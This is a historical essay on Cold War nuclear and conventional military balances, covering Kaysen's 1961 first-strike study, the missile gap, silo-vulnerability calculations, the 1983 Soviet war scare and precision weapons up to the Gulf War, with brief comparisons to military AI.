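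Proposals for preventive war came up again in 1954. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, condemned the idea as contrary to the principles on which the country was founded. Eisenhower then approved a policy paper stating that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war and any acts intended to provoke war. The paper became *NSC 5501* in January 1955.

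Eisenhower also had practical objections. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what the civilized world would do with a starving, ruined area with no government, stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Nitze's team had raised much the same problem in 1950.

### The Berlin study of 1961

The hardest test of the offset was West Berlin, an enclave deep inside East Germany that Soviet troops could have taken in a few days. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded a settlement by December that would have ended Western rights there. President Kennedy had campaigned on a supposed "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but his staff soon concluded that the United States was well ahead. According to The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994), the National Security Council met on 20 July and discussed matters bearing on a first strike.

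If fighting over Berlin went badly, the United States had only one nuclear war plan available, SIOP-62 (the Single Integrated Operational Plan). At full strength, it would have sent about 2,300 bombers and missiles against 1,077 aim points. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) puts the expected deaths at 108 million Soviets and 104 million Chinese. China was a target whether or not it had joined the war. The smaller force kept on alert would by itself have caused about 80 million Soviet casualties, according to Burr (2023).

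Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Kennedy's White House staff, thought this was an absurd response to a lost battle between a few divisions. With help from Rowen, who was by now at the Pentagon, he proposed instead a surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States (Kaysen, 1961, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*). American missiles were too few and too unreliable, so bombers would have to carry it out.

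- The attack had 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 forward bases from which Soviet bombers could set out for the United States, and 16 points covering at most eight sites for intercontinental missiles.
- The 26 forward bases could wait for an hour. That left 62 aim points for the first wave.
- Of these, 42 formed 21 pairs close enough together for one bomber to hit both. The first wave therefore needed 62 − 21 = 41 bombers.
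- A quarter of the bombers might not arrive, so the United States should send 41 ÷ 0.75, or about 55.

The bombers would spread out, fly in below Soviet radar and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. Censors removed some of the assumptions from the released memo, but a summary by Major William Y. Smith, also called *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), preserves several, including the use of one-megaton bombs that would cause little fallout because they would explode in the air. Kaysen estimated that the first raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its forces and tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities were safe as long as American ones were.

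Kaysen called the one-quarter allowance "quite arbitrary". It covered breakdowns and accidents at low altitude, but no losses to Soviet air defenses. Even with this allowance, 41 bombers would arrive only on average, and some targets might get none. Suppose each of the 55 bombers had fixed targets and a one-in-four chance of failing. Fourteen of the 41 routes would have two bombers and 27 would have one, so on average between seven and eight routes would get no bomber (27 × 0.25 + 14 × 0.0625). At least ten of the 62 aim points would escape the first wave, and later raids would have to reach them after the Soviets knew they were under attack.

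Timing was another problem. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported to Kennedy that Soviet missiles needed up to three hours to launch from routine standby, but five to ten minutes if they were fueled and their crews were on alert. Kaysen's own draft instructions told planners to assume that both sides were already on high alert.

The memo estimated that anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet weapons could escape the attack, get past American defenses and hit their targets. Kaysen put the Soviet force at between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons, so even an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of it would leave 100 to 200 megatons. Just a few megatons falling on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million Americans, because New York and Chicago held so many people. The official minimum for American casualties under SIOP-62 was 16 million. The small strike seemed likely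 to kill far fewer Soviet civilians, but nobody could promise that it would kill fewer American ones. Missiles aimed at Western Europe were a further danger, and Kaysen relied on later raids to destroy them or on Khrushchev's good sense not to fire them.

### Why nobody adopted it

Kennedy took the idea of a first strike seriously enough to ask questions about it. Burr (2001) traces the exchanges in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*. On 19 September 1961 Kennedy's military adviser sent Lemnitzer a list of questions, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. The next day General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and long-range missiles, told Kennedy that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should find the key Soviet weapons and strike first. Kennedy did not comment, but asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. On 11 October Lemnitzer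 defended SIOP-62 and wrote that a more flexible plan would have to wait until American forces could better survive an attack. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection.

The immediate reason for the plan also disappeared when Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech with Kennedy's approval that made clear how strong American forces were and hinted at how much the United States knew about Soviet weakness.

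Inside the White House, Kennedy's adviser Ted Sorensen and the staff member Marcus Raskin objected to the study. In a 1986 interview about the dispute for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen conceded that making a plan could be a first step toward using it. But a government that has only a plan for an enormous strike may be more likely to launch one. Kaysen also said that "we weren't very confident" and that neither he nor Rowen thought carrying out the attack was a good idea. The 1961 memo was bolder. It claimed "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success" and said the United States should be prepared to start a general war with its own first strike.

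### Explaining the restraint

A shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States did not wage preventive war before about 1950. It does not explain American restraint after that. By 1953, American bombers could deliver 1,000 warheads, while the Soviet Union had 120, few of which could reach the United States. The explanation would also apply poorly to AI software, which a state can copy in large numbers as soon as it works, although the state may still lack the drones or computers to run it.

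The Soviet army's position in the middle of Europe explains more of American restraint, because it was there throughout the period. The Soviet Union could punish an attack by overrunning American allies even before it had an atomic bomb, and by 1961 it also had missiles that could hit those allies. The geography was specific to the Cold War, but in general a lead in one weapon does not protect a state or its allies from a rival's other means of attack.

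It is harder to judge how much moral and political limits mattered. *Politically unthinkable* (2024) examines why nuclear use is so common in scenarios and so rare in real crises, and notes that the scenarios typically rest on assessments of nuclear capabilities. Truman's and Ridgway's objections were probably sincere. But nearly every moral objection came with a military one, so there is no clear case of an American president turning down an attack that he expected to succeed with few losses. The same governments also prepared to kill more than 100 million people if war came, so they objected more to starting the war than to the killing. That reluctance might be weaker if the attack were an act of sabotage that killed few people and was easy to deny.

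The United States could also stay ahead by building more weapons, so waiting weakened its position less than the phrase "wasting asset" implies. The same would hold for any technology that the leader can keep improving.

Uncertainty about whether a strike would succeed is consistent with American restraint at both ends of the period. In the late 1940s the United States had poor information about where Soviet atomic plants were and when they would produce a bomb. In 1961 it had far better intelligence and a very large advantage, but still could not tell whether a first strike would leave the Soviet Union with no usable weapons or with most of them. Of the possible explanations, this one should carry over best to other technologies, especially those harder to see than a missile site. But uncertainty does not always lead to caution. Power distrusted the latest estimate that the Soviets had only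 about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. He wanted to strike first if war was inevitable, but Kennedy did not think it was.

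## The missile gap, the window of vulnerability and the Soviet war scare, 1957–1983

General Power had some reason to distrust the estimate of about 20 Soviet launch pads. Three years earlier, American intelligence had thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. That "missile gap" was the first of three misjudged gaps in the nuclear balance between 1957 and 1983. In the second, many Americans believed that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American missiles in the ground. In the third, some Soviet leaders had a similar fear about the United States.

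### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the SS-6. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A bomber needed hours to reach the United States, but a missile needed about half an hour, and there was no defense against it.

American analysts knew about the tests, but not how many missiles the Soviet Union was building or where it would put them. That December they judged that the Soviet program had "an extremely high priority" and might be a crash effort. A CIA history (1975) treats this estimate as the start of the controversy. In August 1958, analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

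According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the gap came from comparing these forecasts with the number of missiles the United States had programmed. Comparing what a rival might build with what Washington had decided to build was almost bound to produce a gap. The CIA talking paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* concedes that the 1957–1960 estimates "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects, but denies that they caused the scare. The analysts made no such comparison and did not publish their figures, though politicians on both sides used them. British analysts had very similar evidence and made more accurate forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, so the American assumptions were at least partly to blame for the overestimates.

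Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But the SS-6 was a poor weapon, huge and slow to fuel, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful while it waited for a better design.

Satellite photographs did most to settle whether there was a missile gap. The first American photographic satellites, code-named Corona, began returning film in August 1960. Early in 1961 the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Gilpatric, personally searched the photographs for Soviet launchers and found none, according to Military Wiki. That September a new *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) made a "sharp downward revision", to between 10 and 25 launchers. Agents and intercepted signals also contributed to the revision.

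The missile gap favored the United States, which by then had dozens of ICBMs and its first missile submarines. The photographs that ended American fears of a Soviet lead also showed where the few Soviet launchers were, which helped make Kaysen's 1961 first-strike study conceivable.

Kennedy had already sped up two missile programs in the spring of 1961, before the revised estimate, and he did not reverse that decision afterward. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 missile submarines. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. The Soviet Union now faced a real missile gap, which Khrushchev tried to narrow cheaply in 1962 by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. His successors narrowed it at great expense by building more than 1,000 ICBMs.

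### Wohlstetter's case for survivable forces

Even an accurate count of missiles would not have shown whether either side could strike first and escape retaliation. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, had been studying that problem since the early 1950s. The Air Force had asked RAND where to put its overseas bomber bases. Wohlstetter and three colleagues, one of them Rowen, compared four arrangements:

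- keeping bombers at overseas bases in wartime, as the Air Force then planned
- operating from bases further from the Soviet Union
- basing bombers in the United States and refueling them in the air
- basing them in the United States and landing overseas only to refuel.

The Air Force had planned to station the bombers it was buying for deterrence at overseas bases near the Soviet Union. These bases shortened the flight to the target, but they also shortened the flight for Soviet bombers, and a surprise attack could catch most of the American force on the ground. Tankers for refueling in the air were expensive. The team recommended using overseas bases only for brief refueling stops, because a bomber that was there for a few hours was much harder to catch than one stationed there.

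In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) generalized the argument. He wrote that a force deters only if it can retaliate after the enemy has struck, and so disputed the common assumption that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other. For retaliation to succeed, some weapons must survive, leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through, and the weapons must then reach enemy territory, penetrate its defenses and destroy their targets despite shelters and dispersal. If 80 percent of a force gets through each of five such stages, only about a third gets through all of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Wohlstetter added that the system must also be affordable and safe to run every day in peacetime.

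*The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 comment in Air & Space Forces Magazine, concluded that the American deterrent had to be overwhelming. That does not follow from Wohlstetter's test, which is how many weapons would be left after an attack. More bombers at the same exposed bases might only give the enemy more to destroy, whereas a smaller force hidden at sea could be safe.

Wohlstetter's word "delicate" is easier to dispute. In 1961 the Soviet force was small, slow to launch and badly exposed, about as close as any superpower's force came to the vulnerability he feared, and Kaysen still couldn't promise Kennedy that a first strike would destroy it. But Wohlstetter's advice helps explain why the balance became sturdier over the next two decades, as both countries put missiles into silos and submarines.

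### The window of vulnerability

Silos protected missiles as long as attacking warheads were inaccurate. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed large, accurate missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, each carrying several warheads that could hit separate targets. One missile could now threaten several silos, so the attacker could destroy more missiles than it used.

Paul Nitze, who had led the work on NSC 68, set out the danger in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. In his scenario, the Soviet Union destroyed most American ICBMs with part of its force and kept the rest aimed at American cities. The president would still have submarines, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos and were mainly useful against cities. If he fired them, the Soviet Union would destroy American cities in return, so he might give in. Nitze worried most that Soviet leaders who understood this would take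 greater risks in a crisis and might win without firing anything.

Later that year George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts, known as *Team B*, write a rival assessment from the same secret evidence. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led their best-known panel, which included Nitze. The panel accused the CIA's analysts of *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, and concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

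Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging was reasonable, but its own methods were worse. The panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. If a lack of evidence could be treated as evidence of concealment, there was no way to show that a gap did not exist. Team B also predicted that the Soviet Union would have about twice as many Backfire bombers by 1984 as it actually had.

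The fear spread beyond Team B. In 1974, as secretary of state, Henry Kissinger dismissed nuclear superiority as meaningless. By 1979 he held that American superiority had been valuable and that a coming Soviet superiority was worrying (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on closing the "window of vulnerability". Time's *Closing a Window, Slowly* reported that as president he had decided to build a large new missile, the MX, and a new bomber, and that there were serious doubts they would close the window.

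### How to calculate an attack on silos

The window rested on a calculation with two main quantities. The *lethal radius* (LR) is the distance within which an explosion destroys a silo. It depends on the power of the warhead and the strength of the silo. The *circular error probable* (CEP) is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If warheads scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one of them destroys the silo is

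**single-shot kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)**

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, this gives a chance of one half. When the lethal radius is 1.5 times the CEP, the exponent is 2.25 and the chance is 0.79. If engineers then halve the CEP, the ratio doubles to 3, the exponent becomes 9, and the chance is 0.998. Getting the same improvement from a bigger explosion would take a warhead about eight times as powerful, because lethal radius grows only with the cube root of explosive power. Guidance therefore mattered a great deal, and improvements to it could alter the balance even though satellites could not photograph them.

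Some missiles also malfunction. If 86 percent work, the chance that a shot destroys its silo drops from 0.79 to about 0.68. An attacker who sends two warheads at each of 1,000 silos should then expect 1,000 × (1 − 0.68)², or about 102 silos, to survive. With the smaller CEP, the chance per shot is 0.86 and only about 20 silos survive. At that accuracy, nearly all failed shots are due to malfunctions, so better aim would hardly help.

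In 1983 the Soviet Union had more than 5,000 ICBM warheads. Firing two at each of the 1,047 American silos would have used 2,094 of them, leaving more than half, at least on paper.

### What the calculation left out

Multiplying the two chances of failure is valid only if the shots are independent, but warheads of the same design can share an error. Neither country had fired its missiles over the North Pole at the other, so neither could know before an attack whether small mistakes about gravity or the atmosphere along that route might shift every warhead the same way. If the warheads all landed around a point one CEP from the target, each shot's chance of destroying its silo would fall from 0.68 to 0.50, and about 250 silos would survive instead of 102.

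The blast, radiation and debris from the first warhead could also destroy or deflect the second if it arrived soon afterward, a problem known as *fratricide*. A long delay between the two would avoid this but give the defender time to launch its missiles.

| Assumption | Silos surviving out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Original example: two independent shots, each with a 0.68 chance | 102 |
| CEP halved | 20 |
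| Every warhead's aim shifted by one CEP | 250 |
| First explosion always ruins the second warhead | 226 |

These examples use round numbers, but they show how much the answer changes when one assumption changes. Actual estimates also changed, as in 1985, when American intelligence concluded that the SS-19 was considerably less accurate than it had believed, and therefore a much weaker threat to silos.

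Even a perfect attack on silos would have left most American warheads intact. The ICBMs carried about 2,150, but submarines carried about 5,000, and more than half of the submarines were usually at sea. The United States might also have launched its ICBMs on warning, in which case the attack would have hit empty silos. Relying on this was dangerous because American warning centers had false alarms in November 1979, when someone loaded a training program into the live system, and in June 1980, when a computer chip failed.

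Nitze could accept most of this, since his argument depended on whether a president would use the surviving submarines. But it required Soviet leaders to risk their country's survival on the president not using them. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an attack on the silos would kill between 2 and 20 million Americans, mostly through fallout. No Soviet leader could have been confident that a president would treat that as a limited attack. A writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine also pointed out that the window thesis was purely Western and that no Soviet authority supported it.

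### The Scowcroft Commission

Reagan still had to decide where to put the MX. In January 1983 he gave the problem to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser. The commission reported three months later (President's Commission on Strategic Forces, 1983). *Notes and Comment* (1983), in *The New Yorker*, said the commission had "simply erased" the window of vulnerability it had been asked to close.

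The Scowcroft Commission accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the American silos with part of its ICBM force. But it argued that a problem of timing would prevent an attacker from dealing with the silos separately from the rest of the American nuclear force.

Soviet submarines close to the American coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, while Soviet ICBMs took about half an hour to reach the American missile silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, nuclear weapons would explode at the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the silos were hit. The president could then launch the American ICBMs knowing that an attack was under way. If the submarines waited to fire so that all the missiles landed together, the American bombers would take off as soon as radar and satellites detected the Soviet ICBMs. Either way, much of one force would escape.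 This reasoning did not cover an attack on the silos alone. For that case, the commission relied on American submarines and bombers, and on Soviet doubts about whether the plan would work.

The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, which did nothing to protect them. It wanted the MX to show resolve, to encourage the Soviet Union to negotiate and to threaten Soviet silos in turn. An article from the Belfer Center argued that the commission mainly wanted a political compromise after earlier panels had failed to find a technical solution. The compromise worked, at least at first, and Reagan endorsed it within two weeks.

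For the longer term, the commission proposed a small missile with a single warhead. The MX carried ten, so an attacker could destroy ten warheads with two. Destroying a single-warhead missile would also take two, leaving the attacker worse off and strengthening crisis stability by reducing the incentive to strike first. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles and canceled the small missile after the Cold War ended.

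### Operation RYAN

While Americans worried about Soviet missiles, the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, worried that the Soviet Union was falling behind. In May 1981 its head, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the Reagan administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He ordered a worldwide search for warning signs. The search became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

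The name RYAN also referred to a computer model that the KGB developed in the 1970s, on the premise that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. About 200 employees fed it military, economic and political data, and specialists chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the government declassified in 2015.

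The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, have a comfortable margin at 70 and be dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. According to one report, the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within weeks of dropping below 40, but the Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had made any plans based on the model.

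A combined score of this kind is a poor guide to whether a first strike would succeed, since a country can be much poorer than its rival and still have missiles that would survive one. According to the Board, American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could still deliver some 1,500 warheads, though this was only about a quarter of the 6,100 its war plans required.

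Soviet forces did have serious weaknesses. No long-range bombers were on alert, and only 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were at sea or on their way to their patrol areas. Retaliation therefore depended heavily on launching the silo missiles before American warheads arrived. By 1983, new radars and satellites had increased the warning time for an ICBM attack to about 30 minutes.

At the end of that year, NATO began to deploy the Pershing II, a fast and accurate missile, in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that it would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes, less than they had before they built the new radars and satellites. This fear rested partly on an overestimate of the missile's range, made either by mistake or out of deliberate caution. Warsaw Pact sources put the range at 2,500 kilometers, but it was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

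Missile defense seemed to make an American first strike more feasible. In March 1983 Reagan announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. A shield that stopped nine warheads in ten would let through 1,000 out of 10,000, too many to protect the country. But if an American first strike had already cut the Soviet force to 1,500, the same shield would let through only 150. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found this reasoning in Warsaw Pact documents: the new MX and submarine missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons, and the shield would deal with the rest. But Reagan wrote in his diary that the shield might take 20 years or more.

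The search for warning signs produced many meaningless reports. Moscow told KGB officers in London to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. When they reported a local blood donor campaign, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. Most of the officers doubted that an attack was coming, but they reported whatever matched Moscow's list of signs. According to the Board, alarm in Moscow led to more reports, which increased the alarm.

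### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practiced its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. That year's exercise included new release procedures and simulated each stage of alert, from normal readiness upward. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

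The Soviet response was unusual. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and most flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. Leonard Perroots, the senior American air intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness. The Board thought he was right but said he and his colleagues had acted on instinct, without guidance about Soviet fears.

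How close this came to war is still disputed. In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts were confident that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board rejected that confidence, concluding that Soviet leaders had been genuinely worried and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger", though it said the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. The National Security Archive (2015), which had fought for 12 years to get the Board's study released, was less cautious and announced that it showed the war scare was real.

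Miles thinks the near-miss is a myth. Much of the case for it comes from one source, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. According to East German records, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said a month before the exercise that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. The KGB did not settle the final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting over the airliner, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic business. Miles also cites the false alarm on the night of 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once, which suggests that it did not expect an attack.

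Part of Miles's case is that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons and an attack under its cover would have been most likely. In the Board's account, the alert ended with the exercise, by 11 November. The dates of the exercise have also been disputed, and Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter replying to another skeptic, used a declassified Air Force report to correct them. The KGB's archives are closed, and the Soviet officials who later denied any scare had reasons to play it down.

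Still, Miles has the better evidence on whether the Politburo expected an attack that week or discussed striking first, since nobody has produced a document showing that it did either. The Board is more convincing about the wider Soviet fear of a surprise attack, and Miles largely accepts that this fear existed. The Soviet military had been preparing for such an attack since about 1980 and had made costly changes, such as cutting the launch time for submarines on duty from four hours to 20 minutes. Local commanders could have misread an incident during the exercise even if the Politburo was calm.

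Soviet leaders' greatest fear may have been close to Nitze's. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting.

The Board mainly criticized the analysts of 1984 for asking only which explanation was most likely, and not what would happen if they were wrong. Even if there was only a 10 percent chance that the Soviet fear was genuine, dismissing it as propaganda could have led to nuclear war, while taking it seriously would have done little harm. The Board also accused the analysts of mirror-imaging, the same fault that Team B had found in the CIA. Team B's attempt to correct that fault in 1976 had exaggerated the Soviet threat, whereas in 1984 the fault itself led analysts to dismiss a fear that was at least partly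 real.

The scare faded during 1984, mainly because the attack did not come. By midyear, KGB officers returning to London from Moscow had the impression that headquarters was less worried about a surprise attack than about an American breakthrough in weapons technology.

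## Precision weapons and the Soviet response, 1973–1991

By 1984 Soviet commanders were worried about new American non-nuclear weapons that combined radar, computers and guided missiles to destroy tanks far behind the front line. The United States had fielded very little of this equipment. Pentagon officials later called the effort the second offset. People compare AI with this offset more often than with any other because it depended on microelectronics and software. In *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*, Tomes (2004) dates the main period of innovation from 1973 to 1986. The first large test of these weapons was the Gulf War of 1991.

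### The problem in Europe

By the 1970s the first offset, the threat to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons, had lost much of its force because American planners doubted that European governments would approve nuclear use early enough to stop the tanks. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had more tanks and artillery than NATO and was modernizing both. NATO especially feared the *second echelon*, the divisions that would wait behind the first attackers and advance through any gap. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) reports that one Pentagon research office reasoned that if NATO waited until the tanks came into view, a NATO company might face a whole battalion, at odds of at least three to one.

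William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research, told Congress in early 1978 that guided weapons would let the United States avoid competing "tank for tank". He wanted American forces to see every valuable target on the battlefield, hit any target they could see and destroy any target they could hit. Most of the parts already existed or were in development, including the laser-guided bombs that American aircraft had dropped in Vietnam. The new idea was to join sensors, data links and guided weapons into a single system.

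### Assault Breaker

In 1975 Leland Strom, a radar expert at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, suggested using one radar to follow both a group of moving tanks and the missile fired at them. The radar could then steer the missile to the tanks. A laboratory study developed the idea, and in 1976 a Pentagon advisory board endorsed it, noting that nobody had tried to put the technologies together. DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, approved the Assault Breaker program in May 1978. It was supposed to work like this:

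1. An aircraft flying some distance from the front finds moving vehicles with its radar, called Pave Mover.
2. A coordination center combines the radar data with other intelligence and quickly picks a target.
3. A launcher fires a missile, which at first steers by its own instruments.
4. The aircraft corrects the missile's course as the tanks move.
5. The missile releases *submunitions*, small weapons that search the ground for tanks and attack them individually.

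Fossum worried that this chain was fragile. As with Wohlstetter's stages of nuclear retaliation, every step had to work.

DARPA tried two kinds of antitank submunition. One homed in on a tank and hit it. The other, called Skeet, fired a metal slug at the tank from about 100 meters away. Skeet-type weapons cost a fifth to a tenth as much, but the homing type could search about 50 times as much ground, or five to ten times as much per dollar.

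The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* counts 14 test flights in 1981 and 1982, most of which had problems. In the last test, late in 1982, five homing submunitions each hit a different tank. But the tanks were stationary, and a radar on the ground stood in for the one on the aircraft. The Skeets hit no targets in the final tests. Van Atta and colleagues still consider the concept proven, while the *Directory* says that high costs and limited success ended the program. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the program had shown that the parts could work together once but was still far from producing a weapon that worked in battle.

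The next stage was slow, partly for technical reasons and partly because neither the Army nor the Air Force wanted to depend on the other. In 1978 a senior Army general told a DARPA manager that the Army didn't like missiles. The Air Force preferred cruise missiles. In May 1984 the two services agreed to develop separate missiles and share a radar aircraft.

| System | Part of the original idea | Development | First use in war |
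| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSTARS radar aircraft | Finding and following vehicles | Full development from 1985; full production approved in 1996 | 1991, with two aircraft still in development |
| ATACMS missile | Striking far behind the front | Full development approved in 1986; early production from 1989 | 1991, but without tank-hunting submunitions |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb carrying Skeets | Destroying tanks | Fielded in the 1990s | 2003 |
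| BAT homing submunition | Destroying tanks | Begun in 1984; limited deliveries from 2002 | The Army canceled the missile version in 2003 |

DARPA, on its *Assault Breaker* page, credits the program with laying the foundation for several successful weapons. Van Atta and colleagues are more cautious about how much credit DARPA deserves, and conclude that the technologies arrived too late to have much influence on the Cold War. That is true of the balance of forces in Europe, but the program had already influenced how Soviet officers expected that balance to change.

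### Stealth, the secret part

The United States discussed Assault Breaker in open congressional hearings, so Soviet officers could follow much of its progress. But the United States developed stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar, in great secrecy to get the longest possible lead. DARPA funded two test aircraft, and Perry then started a program to deliver a combat version, the F-117, in only four years, skipping the usual prototype stage. The F-117 became operational in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988.

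Stealth therefore came closer than Assault Breaker to being a sudden lead. The program moved quickly because Perry supervised it closely and the Air Force did not have to take money for it from programs it cared about more. When the Air Force first agreed to help pay for the test aircraft, it saw little value in a plane that was slow, not very maneuverable and able to fly only at night.

### Ogarkov's military revolution

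Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to September 1984, told the army newspaper *Red Star* in May 1984 that conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. He said their longer range would expose whole countries to attack from the start of a war, and he expected the opening operations to matter far more than before. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces how he came to this view. Ogarkov thought nuclear arsenals had grown so large that neither side could disarm the other, which made nuclear weapons less useful and new conventional ones more important.

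Other Soviet commanders agreed. They wrote about *reconnaissance-strike complexes*, their term for systems such as Assault Breaker that connect sensors directly to long-range weapons. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, compared the new weapons' destructive power to that of tactical nuclear weapons. This comparison went well beyond Assault Breaker's test results, the best of which was five hits on stationary tanks. FitzGerald notes that Soviet authors often described their own plans as American doctrine, so some of these warnings were probably arguments for buying similar weapons.

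Soviet theorists also expected the distinction between attack and defense to disappear, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010). Assault Breaker supports their prediction. NATO wanted the system to stop an invasion, but a radar that can find tanks advancing toward West Germany can also find tanks defending Kuwait.

The Soviet Union could change its plans fairly easily. Ogarkov wanted to organize a war around one large operation across a whole region, with little or no pause between attacks. A paper from the Virginia Military Institute (2014) describes this as a strategy for fighting a large conventional war with a reasonable chance of avoiding nuclear escalation. The strategy may also have reduced crisis stability, because it gave so much weight to the opening operations. Still, Ogarkov's published answer to the American lead was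 to modernize, and he did not call for an attack before the new weapons arrived.

The Soviet Union could not easily build the electronics for precision weapons. According to a later account by the journalist Leslie Gelb, Ogarkov told him in 1983 that the country would not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution. The political scientist Dima Adamsky argues in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a chapter of his book on military innovation, that Soviet thinkers were ahead of Western ones in understanding the new technology but never put their ideas into practice. American officials eventually borrowed those ideas. In 1992 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, circulated a paper examining whether the Soviet theorists had been right (Watts, *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, 2011).

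### The Gulf War as evidence

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February and stopped about 100 hours later. Around 240 of its roughly 795,000 troops had died, fewer than one in 3,000. Many commentators took the victory as proof of a revolution in warfare, according to *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2025).

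The new systems performed well. F-117s attacked targets behind the kind of Soviet-designed air defenses that had caused American-made aircraft serious trouble in Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The two JSTARS aircraft flew 49 missions and spotted a column of 80 Iraqi vehicles heading for the Saudi town of Khafji. Coalition aircraft then stopped the column. The Army fired 32 ATACMS missiles at targets such as air-defense sites and artillery.

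But guided weapons made up only about 8 percent of the munitions that aircraft dropped, though they accounted for 84 percent of the cost. Most were older bombs fitted with guidance kits. The submunitions at the center of Assault Breaker were not ready.

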